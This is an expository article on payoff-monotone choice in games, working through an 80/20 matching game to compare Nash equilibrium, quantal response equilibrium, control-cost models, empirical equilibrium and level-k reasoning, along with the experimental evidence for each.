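# Do people choose better-paying actions more often? Payoff-monotone choice probabilities and the evidence on learning

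## What it means for choice frequencies to follow payoffs

Payoff monotonicity is the assumption that, when rewards are uncertain, people take actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. It allows for mistakes, so someone may take the worse of two actions four times in ten, as long as they take the better one the other six. It is therefore weaker than the perfect maximization that most of game theory assumes. Velez and Brown (2019) point out in *Empirical equilibrium* that economists who model behaviour in experimental games usually impose some form of payoff monotonicity from the start.

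In economics, a game is a situation in which what a person earns depends on other people's actions as well as her own. A full description lists the players, the actions each can take, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each of a player's actions, and researchers use how often people take each action as a measure of those probabilities. Pooled frequencies can hide differences between people. If half of a group always goes left and the other half always goes right, the pooled frequencies are about the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace the idea of mixed strategies to John von Neumann's work of 1928 and his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern, in which a player whose opponent has exactly opposite interests randomizes to secure the highest average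 payoff she can guarantee herself.

The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, weighted by how likely the other players' actions or chance events are. Maximization means always choosing an action with the highest expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) split this into two conditions, that players choose best responses to their beliefs about the others and that those beliefs are correct. People can meet either condition without meeting the other.

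### The 80/20 game

A small game shows how these ideas are related. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L or R at the same time. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 80, 0 | 0, 20 |
| D | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

The game comes from a family that Friedman and Ward (2019) used in an experiment in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, with different values in place of the 80. They paid in points of probability, so 80 points meant an 80 percent chance of winning $10. If the payoffs were dollars, a cautious player might reasonably prefer a likely 20 to an unlikely 80, and her choices would not follow the average payoff. With probability points, a higher expected payoff means a better chance of winning the $10, whatever her attitude to risk.

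No pair of definite actions is stable here. If player 2 settles on L, player 1 prefers U. Player 2 then prefers R, so player 1 switches to D, and player 2 returns to L. An equilibrium therefore has to involve mixing, and a player who maximizes will mix only between actions that give her the same expected payoff.

Let q be the probability that player 1 chooses U and p the probability that player 2 chooses L. Player 1 expects 80p from U and 20(1 − p) from D. These are equal when 100p = 20, so p = 0.2, and each action then gives her 16. Player 2 expects 20(1 − q) from L and 20q from R. These are equal when q = 0.5, and each action then gives her 10. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses U half the time and player 2 chooses L one time in five.

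In equilibrium, player 2 plays R four times as often as L, even though both pay her the same. Her own payoffs give her no reason to prefer that ratio to any other. It is part of the equilibrium only because it keeps player 1 indifferent.

### Four conditions on choices

Here σ(a) is the probability that a player chooses action a, and π(a) is the action's expected payoff given what the other players do. The first three conditions below apply to a single set of frequencies. Responsiveness applies to a choice rule P, which gives the probability P(a) of each action for any list of payoffs.

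| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak payoff monotonicity | σ(a) > σ(b) ⇒ π(a) > π(b) | If a player uses one action more often than another, it pays strictly more |
| Payoff monotonicity | σ(a) ≥ σ(b) ⇔ π(a) ≥ π(b) | Probabilities and expected payoffs rank the actions identically, ties included |
| Maximization | σ(a) > 0 ⇒ π(a) ≥ π(b) for every b | The player uses only actions with the highest expected payoff |
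| Responsiveness | ∂P(a)/∂π(a) > 0 | Raising one action's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability |

Payoff monotonicity implies the weak form. Suppose a player uses a more often than b. If b paid at least as much as a, payoff monotonicity would require her to use b at least as often as a, a contradiction, so a must pay strictly more. The converse is false because the weak form restricts payoffs only where frequencies differ. As Velez and Brown note, a profile in which everyone picks all actions equally often always satisfies the weak form. In the 80/20 game, if both players toss coins, player 1 earns 40 from U and 10 from D. Her even split satisfies weak payoff monotonicity but violates payoff monotonicity, which requires her to play U more often than D.

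A payoff maximizer can fail either form of monotonicity. When one action is strictly best, she always plays it and satisfies the weak form, but she fails the full form if two inferior actions have different payoffs, because she plays both with probability zero. When several actions tie for best, she can fail the weak form too. In the equilibrium above, player 2 fails it by playing R more often than L even though R does not pay more.

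Which profiles of the 80/20 game are payoff monotone? Take the possible values of U in turn.

Payoff monotonicity requires player 1 to choose U with probability above one half and player 2 to choose L with probability between 0.2 and 0.5. If the probability of U were exactly one half, player 1's two actions would have to pay the same, which happens only when the probability of L is 0.2. But L and R would then pay player 2 the same, so the probability of L would have to be 0.5. If the probability of U were below one half, D would have to pay player 1 more than U, which requires the probability of L to be below 0.2. But L pays player 2 more than R when D is the more common action, so the probability of L would have to be above 0.5. When the probability of U is above one half, U must pay player 1 more than D, which requires the probability of L to be above 0.2, and R pays player 2 more than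 L, which requires it to be below 0.5.

The interior payoff-monotone profiles, in which every action has a positive probability, form a rectangle where the probability of U is between 0.5 and 1 and that of L is between 0.2 and 0.5, excluding the edges. For example, if player 1 chooses U with probability 0.6 and player 2 chooses L with probability 0.3, player 1 expects 24 from U and 14 from D, while player 2 expects 8 from L and 12 from R. Each player chooses the better-paying action more often. The rectangle covers 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, of all possible pairs of mixes. Friedman and Ward find the same region for quantal response equilibrium, a model of play with random error.

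The Nash equilibrium and even mixing by both players are corners of this rectangle, but the rectangle does not include them. Play can come arbitrarily close to the equilibrium and still be payoff monotone. For example, when U has probability 0.51 and L has probability 0.21, player 1 expects 16.8 from U and 15.8 from D, while player 2 expects 9.8 from L and 10.2 from R, so both players choose their better-paying action more often. At the equilibrium itself, each player's two actions pay the same, so no payoff difference justifies player 2 choosing R more often than L.

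Although the condition refers only to rankings, it becomes more demanding as games grow. Three actions can be ranked in six ways, and the ranking of a player's frequencies has to match the ranking of her payoffs. Under Goeree and Louis's bound, the profiles that share one strict ranking for every player make up at most a quarter of all profiles in a game with two players and two actions each, and at most one in 216 with three players and three actions each. A game can have several such sets of profiles, but Goeree, Holt and colleagues (2019) found in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* that the share of all profiles satisfying the ranking condition still shrinks towards zero at a factorial rate as the number of actions rises.

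### What to do about ties

Nash equilibrium and weak payoff monotonicity conflict only over actions with equal payoffs. Weak monotonicity requires these actions to be chosen equally often, because it allows two actions to differ in frequency only if their payoffs differ.

Goeree and colleagues give a decent argument from continuity for the tie rule, which says that equally good actions are chosen equally often. Suppose a person's choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, and she always chooses the better of two actions more often. If the better action's advantage shrinks to zero and then becomes a disadvantage, she chooses it more often before the point of equality and less often after it, so the two frequencies must be equal at that point. The argument depends on its premises, though, and people choose between equally good options for many reasons. Velez and Brown, whose own theory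 uses the rule, call it "somehow uncomfortable" and mention framing effects, rounding and concern for other people's payoffs as ordinary causes of violations.

One response, from Velez and Brown, is to relax the condition by degrees, using a number m between 0 and 1. If action a pays at least as much as action b, the player must use a at least m times as often as b. This is weak payoff monotonicity when m = 1 and no restriction when m = 0. The equilibrium of the 80/20 game satisfies this condition for any m up to one quarter, because player 2 uses L a quarter as often as R, which pays the same.

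Another response is to drop ties from the condition altogether. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, work with the requirement

π(a) > π(b) ⇒ σ(a) ≥ σ(b),

under which a strictly better action is at least as frequent as a worse one and tied actions can have any probabilities at all. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies it. If a pays strictly more than b, then b is not a best response, an equilibrium player never uses b, and a is at least as frequent as zero. Weak payoff monotonicity implies this free-tie version too, so the version covers both the maximizer and the person who errs in an orderly way. In the 80/20 game it admits the whole rectangle with its edges and corners, along with every profile in which U has probability exactly one half, since player 2 is then indifferent and may do as she likes. The separate rule that ties must be even is one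 that, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues observe, every Nash equilibrium of some games violates. The 80/20 game, with its single equilibrium, is one of them.

The free-tie version can allow equilibria that seem implausible. In a game due to Roger Myerson, two players each earn 1 if both choose their first action and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone, and the free-tie version allows it, though hardly anyone would expect to see it. The first action never pays less than the second, so under weak payoff monotonicity each player uses it at least half the time, and no weakly monotone profile comes close to both players always choosing the second. Velez and Brown build their theory on this difference by keeping only the Nash equilibria that weakly monotone play can approach. The equilibrium of the 80/20 game survives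 because it is a corner of the monotone region.

A finite sample can seldom show whether two actions pay exactly the same. If player 2's frequencies are close to 20/80 and her measured payoffs are close to equal, R may pay slightly more, and weak payoff monotonicity would then hold. But it would be hard to attribute a four-to-one difference in frequency to a payoff gap too small to measure, even if R does pay more. The question matters because some professional athletes seem to equalize payoffs while mixing unevenly.

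### Ranking actions and responding to changes

Monotonicity compares how often people choose different actions within one game, at a given set of payoffs. Responsiveness is a claim across games, about how the frequency of a single action changes when its payoff changes. Either property can hold without the other.

Goeree and colleagues give an example of a responsive rule that is not monotone. Three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and a person perceives each payoff with a random error that averages zero. Her errors are large for the first action and tiny for the other two. She quite often mistakes the first action for the best but almost never the second, so she chooses the first more often than the second. Still, raising any action's payoff makes her choose it more often. Goeree and Louis study a rule that is monotone but not responsive, in which only the ranking of payoffs matters. For example,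 someone might choose the better of two actions 70 percent of the time, however much better it is. Doubling the better payoff would not change how often she chooses it. Maximization is also unresponsive, because the probability of choosing an action that is already best cannot rise above 100 percent.

The 80/20 game shows which evidence bears on each of the two claims. If the 80 is replaced with a number X, the Nash equilibrium probability of L is 20/(20 + X). The probability of U stays at one half for any X, because it depends only on player 2's payoffs. Raising player 1's payoff from U therefore changes player 2's behaviour in equilibrium but not player 1's.

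Responsive players would act differently. Suppose X rises but player 1 does not choose U more often. Player 2 then has no reason to play L less often. But if L is at least as common as before and U pays more against it, U's expected payoff rises relative to D's. A responsive player 1 would then choose U more often, which contradicts the supposition. Player 1 must therefore choose U more often, and player 2 must respond by playing L less often. Goeree and colleagues prove this "own-payoff effect" for a closely related game.

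Data can pass the within-game test in every game and still fail across games. For example, players might choose U 80 percent of the time and L 40 percent when X = 40, and U 60 percent and L 30 percent when X = 80. Each pair of frequencies is payoff monotone in its own game. But player 2 plays L less often in the second game, even though her expected payoff from L rises from 4 to 8 and her expected payoff from R falls from 16 to 12. No single responsive rule for player 2 could produce both results.

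### Which payoffs?

So far π(a) has meant an action's actual payoff, given what the other players actually do. The person choosing may not know that payoff. Choices might follow any of at least four kinds of payoff, which can rank the same two actions differently. Suppose player 2 chooses L 30 percent of the time.

The actual expected payoffs are 24 for U and 14 for D, so a player 1 who follows them leans towards U.

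Believed payoffs are calculated from the player's own estimate of what others do. If player 1 thinks L has a 10 percent probability, she expects 8 from U and 18 from D and leans towards D. Her behavior is sensible given her beliefs, but it violates payoff monotonicity under the actual payoffs. Goeree and Louis review experiments that ask players for their beliefs and conclude that those beliefs are generally incorrect, though better than chance.

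The average payoff a player has experienced matters most when nobody has described the game to her. In decisions from experience, people choose repeatedly and learn the payoffs only from the outcomes they see. If player 1 tries U five times, she has about a one in six chance of earning nothing every time. If that happens, her average for U is zero, and a single success with D puts D ahead. She can correct this only if she keeps trying U or sees its forgone payoff, which is what U would have paid in the rounds when she did not choose it.

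The last candidate is the payoff that comes up most often. Player 2 chooses R in seven rounds out of ten, and in each of those D pays 20 and U pays nothing. D therefore pays more in most rounds, even though U pays more on average because of a rare large win. The same conflict occurs throughout the payoff-monotone region of this game, where Player 2 always chooses L less than half the time. Small samples also favor D. A player who tries each action once, picks whichever did better and tosses a coin if they tie will choose D about 60 percent of the time.

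Theories differ on which payoffs, if any, choice frequencies follow. In one view, people respond to actual expected payoffs with random error. In another, they respond to the payoffs they believe each action has. In learning theories, choices depend on what an action has paid so far, while in small-sample theories they depend on a few past outcomes, and so on whatever happens most often. In the remaining view, skilled players make the payoffs of their actions equal, which leaves no ranking for the frequencies to follow.

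## The view that people respond to payoffs with random error

In experiments, psychologists asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People seldom erred when the difference was large, but as it shrank, their answers became closer to random guesses. Economists later applied the same idea to decisions, with expected payoffs in place of brightness or loudness. On this view, a person usually recognizes which action pays more but sometimes makes a mistake, especially when the two pay nearly the same.

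Payoff monotonicity keeps only the least controversial part of this view. It requires that errors do not favour the worse action, but does not specify how large the errors are, what formula links them to payoffs, or why people make them. Someone who took the worse of two actions more often than the better one could hardly be seeking the higher payoff and making random errors. Goeree and colleagues call such behaviour a "weak form of anti-rationality".

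A single inferior choice refutes maximization, and experimenters routinely see such choices. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass it to the other player. A maximizer who reasons back from the last turn takes at once. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that fewer than one player in ten does so in the laboratory.

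Errors matter more in games than in judgements about lights, because players react to each other's errors. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named the higher one pays a small transfer to the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest amount allowed. But if the other player might name a high amount by mistake, a player loses little by naming a high amount too, which makes high amounts even more common. Goeree and colleagues note that in some versions of the game, players in an equilibrium with errors almost always name amounts near the top of the range.

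### Four axioms and a formula

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 to describe play of this kind. Its building block is a quantal response function, which turns a list of expected payoffs into choice probabilities. Goeree and colleagues call the function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: P(a) > 0 for every action, however little it pays.
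- Continuity: P changes smoothly with payoffs, so a tiny change in a payoff cannot make a probability jump.
- Responsiveness: ∂P(a)/∂π(a) > 0.
- Monotonicity: π(a) > π(b) ⇒ P(a) > P(b).

In a regular QRE, each player's choice probabilities are such a function of her actual expected payoffs, which depend on the other players' probabilities. Players make errors, but they correctly anticipate how often others err. The theory therefore keeps the Nash equilibrium assumption that beliefs are correct and drops only the assumption that players best respond.

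Most applied work uses one particular function, the logit rule:

P(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / Σ exp(λπ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. The parameter λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 she picks every action equally often, and as λ grows without limit she almost always picks the best one. With two actions, only the difference between their payoffs matters. If λ = 0.1, a lead of 10 points gives the better action a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 40 points gives it 98 percent.

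In the 80/20 game, let q again be the probability of U and p the probability of L. U pays player 1 100p − 20 more than D, and L pays player 2 20 − 40q more than R. With λ = 0.1 for both players, the logit equilibrium must satisfy

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1(100p − 20))) and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1(20 − 40q))).

The first equation makes q rise with p, and the second makes p fall as q rises, so only one pair can satisfy both. Solving them numerically gives q ≈ 0.72 and p ≈ 0.29. At those frequencies U pays about 23.5 and D about 14.1, while R pays about 14.4 and L about 5.6. Each player uses the better-paying action more often, so the solution lies inside the monotone rectangle, where the probability of U is above 0.5 and the probability of L is between 0.2 and 0.5.

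Other values of λ trace a curve through the rectangle:

| λ | Probability of U | Probability of L | U's payoff minus D's | R's payoff minus L's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 27.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 19.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Player 1 starts at an even split, which is also her Nash equilibrium mix. As sensitivity rises, she moves well away from it, and she returns only when both players have become very sensitive. By λ = 1, player 2 uses R about four times as often as L because R pays slightly more, by 1.4 points. Player 2 also favors R in the Nash equilibrium, but has no payoff reason to do so there because both actions pay the same.

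Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 primer, compare the logit rule with two experiments by Russell Cooper and co-authors, in which players met randomly chosen partners. One was a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 8 each and two defectors 3.5 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. A player who maximizes earnings always defects, but players cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time in the later rounds. In the other game, if exactly one player gave way, that player earned 2 and the other earned 6. Otherwise both earned nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium players give way 25 percent of the time, but in the experiment they did so 37 percent of the time. With λ = 0.4, the logit equilibrium gives about 22 percent cooperation in the first game and about 40 percent giving way in the second. The same λ fits both games well, though Goeree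 and colleagues caution that there is no general reason to expect this across experiments with different subjects and payment methods.

### Shocks to payoffs and the cost of control

Where might the randomness come from? McKelvey and Palfrey's original version, structural QRE, adds a random shock to each action's expected payoff. The player sees the payoffs with the shocks included and picks the highest. With two actions a and b, she chooses a when

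ε(b) − ε(a) < λ(π(a) − π(b)),

where ε(a) and ε(b) are the shocks. If neither shock is more likely to be the larger one, she chooses a half the time when the payoffs are equal and more often when a pays more. Normally distributed shocks produce the probit rule, familiar from statistics. The logit rule comes from independent shocks with what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution.

The shocks can represent mistakes in working out what an action is worth. They can also represent things the player cares about but the researcher does not measure, such as envy, altruism or a dislike of risk, in which case the player is not making a mistake. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that private shocks of this kind can make play look random to everyone else even though each player is choosing a definite best action.

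Because the shocks are added to payoffs, adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the choice probabilities. Goeree and colleagues doubt that this always holds. Someone comparing a few pennies is unlikely to misjudge them by 25 cents, but an error of that size is common when comparing hundreds of dollars. Their regular version of QRE starts from the choice probabilities and makes no assumption about shocks, so it also covers rules in which errors grow with the payoffs.

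Another foundation assumes that accuracy takes effort. In the control-cost model, which Eric van Damme developed, a player chooses her own probabilities, but making the probability of an action very small takes more and more effort. She maximizes her expected payoff minus the sum of c(σ(a)) over her actions, where c(σ(a)) is the effort of playing action a with probability σ(a). The function c is infinite at a probability of zero and falls at a decreasing rate to zero at a probability of one. She therefore reduces the probability of a bad action only until a further reduction is no longer worth the effort.

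A simple example is c(σ) = −k ln σ, where k sets how costly control is. At the player's optimum, π(a) + k/σ(a) is the same for all her actions, so an action that pays more must have a higher probability. In one profile of the 80/20 game, player 1 chooses U with probability 0.6 and player 2 chooses L with probability 0.3. Player 1's expected payoffs are then 24 from U and 14 from D, and player 2's are 8 from L and 12 from R. If k is 12 for player 1, then 24 + 12/0.6 and 14 + 12/0.4 both equal 44. If k is 2.1 for player 2, then 8 + 2.1/0.3 and 12 + 2.1/0.7 both equal 15. With these values of k, the profile is an equilibrium because both players are doing the best they can given their control costs.

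Choice frequencies from a single game cannot separate the two accounts when players have only two actions. Goeree and colleagues show that, in a matching-pennies game much like this one, independent shocks can also generate every profile in the interior of the monotone region if each player has her own error rate.

### The own-payoff effect

Changing a payoff gives a clearer test against Nash equilibrium. When X replaces the 80 in the 80/20 game, player 1 still chooses U half the time in the Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 0.1, she chooses U 50 percent of the time when X is 20, 60 percent when X is 40 and 72 percent when X is 80. Player 2's probability of choosing L falls from 50 to 40 to 29 percent over the same values of X.

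The direction of the effect does not depend on the logit rule or a particular value of λ, since Goeree and colleagues' proof covers every regular QRE. In their matching-pennies game, the row player earns X if Up meets Left, 1 if Down meets Right, and −1 otherwise. The column player loses 1 in the first two cases and wins 1 otherwise. If X = 1, the game is symmetric, and in any regular QRE both players must choose each action half the time. The row player must choose Up more than half the time if X is above 1, and less than half the time if X is below 1. When X = 9, only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice frequencies are consistent with a regular QRE.

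Experiments support the predicted direction. Goeree and colleagues cite four sets of matching-pennies experiments that show an own-payoff effect, including those by Jack Ochs (1995) and by Goeree and Holt (2001). This is good evidence against Nash equilibrium as a description of how people mix between actions.

That player 1 chooses U more often as X rises is weaker evidence that people follow actual expected payoffs. If she assumed that her opponent was tossing a coin, she would expect X/2 from U and 10 from D, and would also choose U more often as X rose. Player 2's behaviour would be better evidence, because X does not appear in her payoffs and she has no reason to change unless she notices or foresees a change in player 1's behaviour. But in Nash equilibrium she also plays L less often as X rises, so we cannot distinguish between the theories from her response alone.

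The size of the effect is harder to match than its direction. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention two difficulties. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that the logit rule did not fit asymmetric two-action games if both players had to share the same λ. In 2003, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks in matching pennies and could fit the data only after adding a risk-aversion parameter.

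### Whether data could ever refute the theory

Haile and colleagues have a more basic objection. If the shocks can follow any distribution with a mean of zero, QRE can exactly reproduce any choice frequencies in a single game, provided every action has positive probability. We would then learn nothing about behaviour from a good fit.

For example, suppose a person chooses between two actions that pay 1 and 2. The better action has no shock, while the worse one has a shock of +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten. The shock averages zero, as the theory requires. But nine times in ten the worse action appears to pay 3, so the person chooses it 90 percent of the time. Changing the odds, and adjusting the negative shock to keep the average at zero, can produce any other percentage.

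Giving both shocks the same distribution does not help if they can depend on each other. Suppose the better action's shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. The worse action's shock is always 2 higher, except that it wraps round to the bottom of the range when it would pass 10. Both shocks then have the same distribution, but the person still picks the worse action nine times in ten. Haile and colleagues extend both constructions to any finite game.

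Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses the theory in this form. Every application that Haile and colleagues knew of took the shocks to be independent and identically distributed, which rules out both tricks. It is enough to assume the weaker condition that the shocks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them among the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Two actions with equal payoffs then have equal probabilities. Raising one of the payoffs raises that action's probability and lowers the other's, so the choices are monotone.

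Goeree and colleagues impose monotonicity directly in their regular QRE. Researchers can check it without estimating anything, by comparing how actions rank by frequency and by payoff in the same game.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a version of QRE that researchers do not use. Haile and colleagues still have a point about how much a good fit is worth. Monotonicity excludes 85 percent of all outcomes in the 80/20 game, but in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma it excludes only cooperation rates of one half or more, which Goeree and colleagues concede is not much.

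The logit rule can also be less restrictive than it looks. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper in which one action is almost never chosen once λ passes a certain level. Above that level, varying λ can produce almost any split between the other two actions, provided that a particular one of them is chosen at least as often as the other, so a researcher is fitting one number with one parameter. Haile and colleagues suggest working out which outcomes the model could not have produced before treating a good fit as support for it.

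They consider comparisons between games more promising. Suppose the distribution of shocks stays the same when the payoffs change, and a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to the other. The probability of choosing the top-ranked action then cannot fall, and neither can the combined probability of the top two, the top three, and so on. For example, if the expected payoffs of three actions change by +3, +1 and −1, the combined probability of the first two cannot fall.

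This test depends on the shocks staying the same when the stakes change, and they may not. Many researchers have also estimated a new λ for each treatment, which makes the comparison a much weaker test.

Monotonicity itself has failed in some data. Velez and Brown use games in which one action weakly dominates another, so it never pays less and sometimes pays more. A weakly payoff-monotone player must choose the dominating action at least as often as the dominated one, whatever the other players do. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding what the item is worth to you weakly dominates every other bid. Velez and Brown report violations in experimental data on these auctions and on the pivotal mechanism, a procedure for making group decisions. In data on dominant-strategy games and fair-division games, they also find strong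 support for the looser claim that players tend to choose better-paying actions more often.

### What changes with three actions

Velez and Brown (2023) prove in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium* that, in any finite game, a profile in which every action has positive probability is payoff monotone if and only if it is a regular QRE for some choice of response functions. In a single game, regular QRE therefore requires only that choice probabilities be payoff monotone and that every action have positive probability.

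Their proof uses control costs. At an optimum, the difference between two actions' payoffs must equal the difference between the slopes of the cost curve at their two probabilities. If the profile is payoff monotone, more probable actions have higher payoffs, so the slopes must rise with probability. A convex cost curve can always be drawn with such slopes at those probabilities, and that curve makes the profile an equilibrium.

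Models with added shocks do not cover every payoff-monotone profile. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, give an example in which player 2 almost always takes her dominant action, and player 1's three actions differ in payoff only when she does not. The payoff gap between the best action and the middle one is twice the gap between the middle one and the worst. Suppose player 1 chooses the worst action 3 percent of the time, the middle one 35 percent and the best one 62 percent. This profile is payoff monotone, but the logit rule cannot produce it. Under that rule, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on their payoff gap, and doubling the gap squares the ratio. The middle action is nearly 12 times as common as the worst, so the best would have to be about 136 times as common as the middle one, but it is less than twice as common.

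Neither the logit rule nor any other rule with exchangeable shocks can give the middle action a probability above one third in this game. If the three shocks are 0, x and y, with 0 < x < y, exchangeability makes all six ways of assigning them to the actions equally likely. The middle action is never chosen in the three orders that give the best action a larger shock than the middle one. In one of the other three orders, the worst action gets y, the middle action x and the best action 0. If the middle action is chosen there, its payoff must exceed the worst action's by more than y − x. The best action's payoff exceeds the middle one's by even more, so the middle action is not chosen when the worst action gets 0, the middle one y and the best one x. The middle action is therefore chosen in at most two of the six orders. Velez and Brown prove, with a longer argument, that the same limit holds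 for all additive shocks that lead to payoff-monotone choices in every game.

The theorem of Haile and colleagues implies that a researcher could still choose a distribution of shocks that fits the 3, 35 and 62 percent. The same distribution would violate monotonicity in some other game. Whenever at least one player has three or more actions, a researcher who assumes additive shocks must therefore either accept violations of monotonicity in some games or leave some monotone behaviour unexplained.

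If players ranked their actions perfectly but treated the best two as close substitutes, the logit rule would fit badly, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that choices did not follow payoffs. The choices would follow the payoff ranking but would not respond to the sizes of the payoff gaps in the way additive shocks require. Velez and Brown suggest control-cost models as an alternative, because a cost curve with a limited number of segments can fit any monotone profile in which every action has positive probability.

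### Which equilibria monotone play can approach

Velez and Brown call a Nash equilibrium empirical if some sequence of weakly payoff-monotone profiles converges to it. They reason that if real play is weakly monotone, data can come arbitrarily close to these equilibria and to no other Nash equilibria.

In Myerson's game, two players earn 1 each only if both choose their first action. Weakly monotone players choose the first action at least half the time, so the equilibrium in which both choose the second fails this test. The equilibrium in which both choose the first is empirical because it is itself payoff monotone.

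Rank-dependent choice equilibrium, from Goeree, Holt and colleagues, also doesn't assume a particular response function, but it cannot make this selection. It allows any split of probability among actions with equal payoffs, and every Nash equilibrium satisfies this version of monotonicity.

Play could approach an equilibrium without the players getting closer to maximizing their payoffs. For example, a player who ignores payoffs might split evenly between her actions in a game whose equilibrium calls for an even split. Velez and Brown show that allowing for such cases does not enlarge the set of empirical equilibria, because every empirical equilibrium is also a limit of regular QRE in which the players come closer and closer to maximizing.

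In Myerson's game, older theories also reject the second equilibrium, because its actions are weakly dominated. Their predictions differ from those of empirical equilibrium when each player gains a third action. A player who chooses the third action loses at least 7, whatever the other does. If one player chooses the first action and the other chooses the third, both lose an additional c. Near the equilibrium where both choose the second action, the third action pays much less than the first, so monotone players use the first at least as often as the third. When c is no more than 1, the first action then pays at least as much as the second, so play cannot stay near that equilibrium. When c is 100,000, the first action pays more than the second only if the other player chooses the first more than 100,000 times as often as the third. Monotone players can easily choose it less often than that,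 so empirical equilibrium does not reject the equilibrium in this case.

Velez and Brown acknowledge that nobody should expect behaviour to change abruptly at c = 1. Still, fear of a huge loss could plausibly keep people away from the first action, but Myerson's stricter criterion, proper equilibrium, rules out the cautious outcome however large the loss.

A serious objection to empirical equilibrium is that if a game's payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the chance that it would remove even one Nash equilibrium would be zero. Velez and Brown answer that the games that matter are not drawn at random. Designers of auctions and matching procedures deliberately write rules that create ties, and the equilibria of these games often include weakly dominated actions. In second-price auction experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin and by Shengwu Li, players used their dominant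 strategy less than 30 percent of the time, so a theory that rules out dominated actions from the start excludes much of what people do.

They illustrate this with a game about dividing 40 units between two partners. Each partner bids 10, 15 or 20, and the higher bidder takes the total and pays the other the amount of the winning bid. Ties go to the stronger partner, and the total shrinks to 20 units if the weaker partner wins. For the weaker partner, a bid of 10 weakly dominates a bid of 15. But if she always bids 10, the stronger partner also bids 10 and keeps 30 units. If she bids 15 at least a third of the time, the stronger partner does at least as well by bidding 15 and keeping 25 units as by bidding 10.

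In one empirical equilibrium, both partners bid 10. In all the others, the stronger partner bids 15 and the weaker one bids 15 between a third and a half of the time. The weaker partner cannot bid 15 more than half of the time because monotonicity rules out using a dominated bid more often than the bid that dominates it. An even split of 20 units each is also a Nash outcome, but no empirical equilibrium produces it. In some sessions of their experiments on equivalent games, Velez and Brown found play consistent with a Nash equilibrium in which the stronger partner bids 15 and the weaker one sometimes does too.

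## The view that people respond to the payoffs they believe in

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) requires players to know exactly how often the others err. This is demanding, since even a researcher can only approximate the logit equilibrium of the 80/20 game numerically. Goeree and Louis quote an unnamed behavioural economist who liked "the Q and the R but not the E", meaning quantal response but not the assumption of equilibrium.

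The alternative is to keep the link between choices and payoffs but let players be wrong about each other. Let π̂(a) be a player's believed payoff from action a. Her choices are monotone in believed payoffs if

σ(a) ≥ σ(b) ⇔ π̂(a) ≥ π̂(b).

On this view, a person is more likely to choose an action the more she believes it pays. If her beliefs rank the actions correctly, she is also more likely to choose the actions that actually pay more. If they don't, her mistake is in predicting the payoffs rather than in how she responds to her predictions.

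### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, introduced level-k models in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player usually chooses every action with equal probability. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and takes the action with the highest expected payoff against them. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level 1 and best responds to that belief. Every player above level 0 assumes that the others reason exactly one step less than she does, and she responds perfectly to that belief.

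In the 80/20 game, player 1 earns 80 if the players choose U and L, and 20 if they choose D and R. Player 2 earns 20 in the other two cases. The first four levels are as follows.

| Level | Player 1 expects L | Player 1 chooses | Player 2 expects U | Player 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | U | 50% | L or R (both pay 10) |
| 2 | 50% | U | 100% | R |
| 3 | 0% | D | 100% | R |
| 4 | 0% | D | 0% | L |

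Suppose every player 1 is level 1 or level 2, so all of them choose U. Among players 2, a quarter are level 1 and mix evenly, and three quarters are level 2 and choose R. L then occurs 12.5 percent of the time, so U pays 80 × 0.125 = 10 and D pays 20 × 0.875 = 17.5. Every player 1 therefore chooses the action that actually pays less, which is the reverse of monotone. Each still chooses correctly given her belief that L occurs half the time, which would make U worth 40 and D only 10. Player 2's choices are monotone in actual payoffs, because 87.5 percent of them are R, which pays 20, while L pays nothing.

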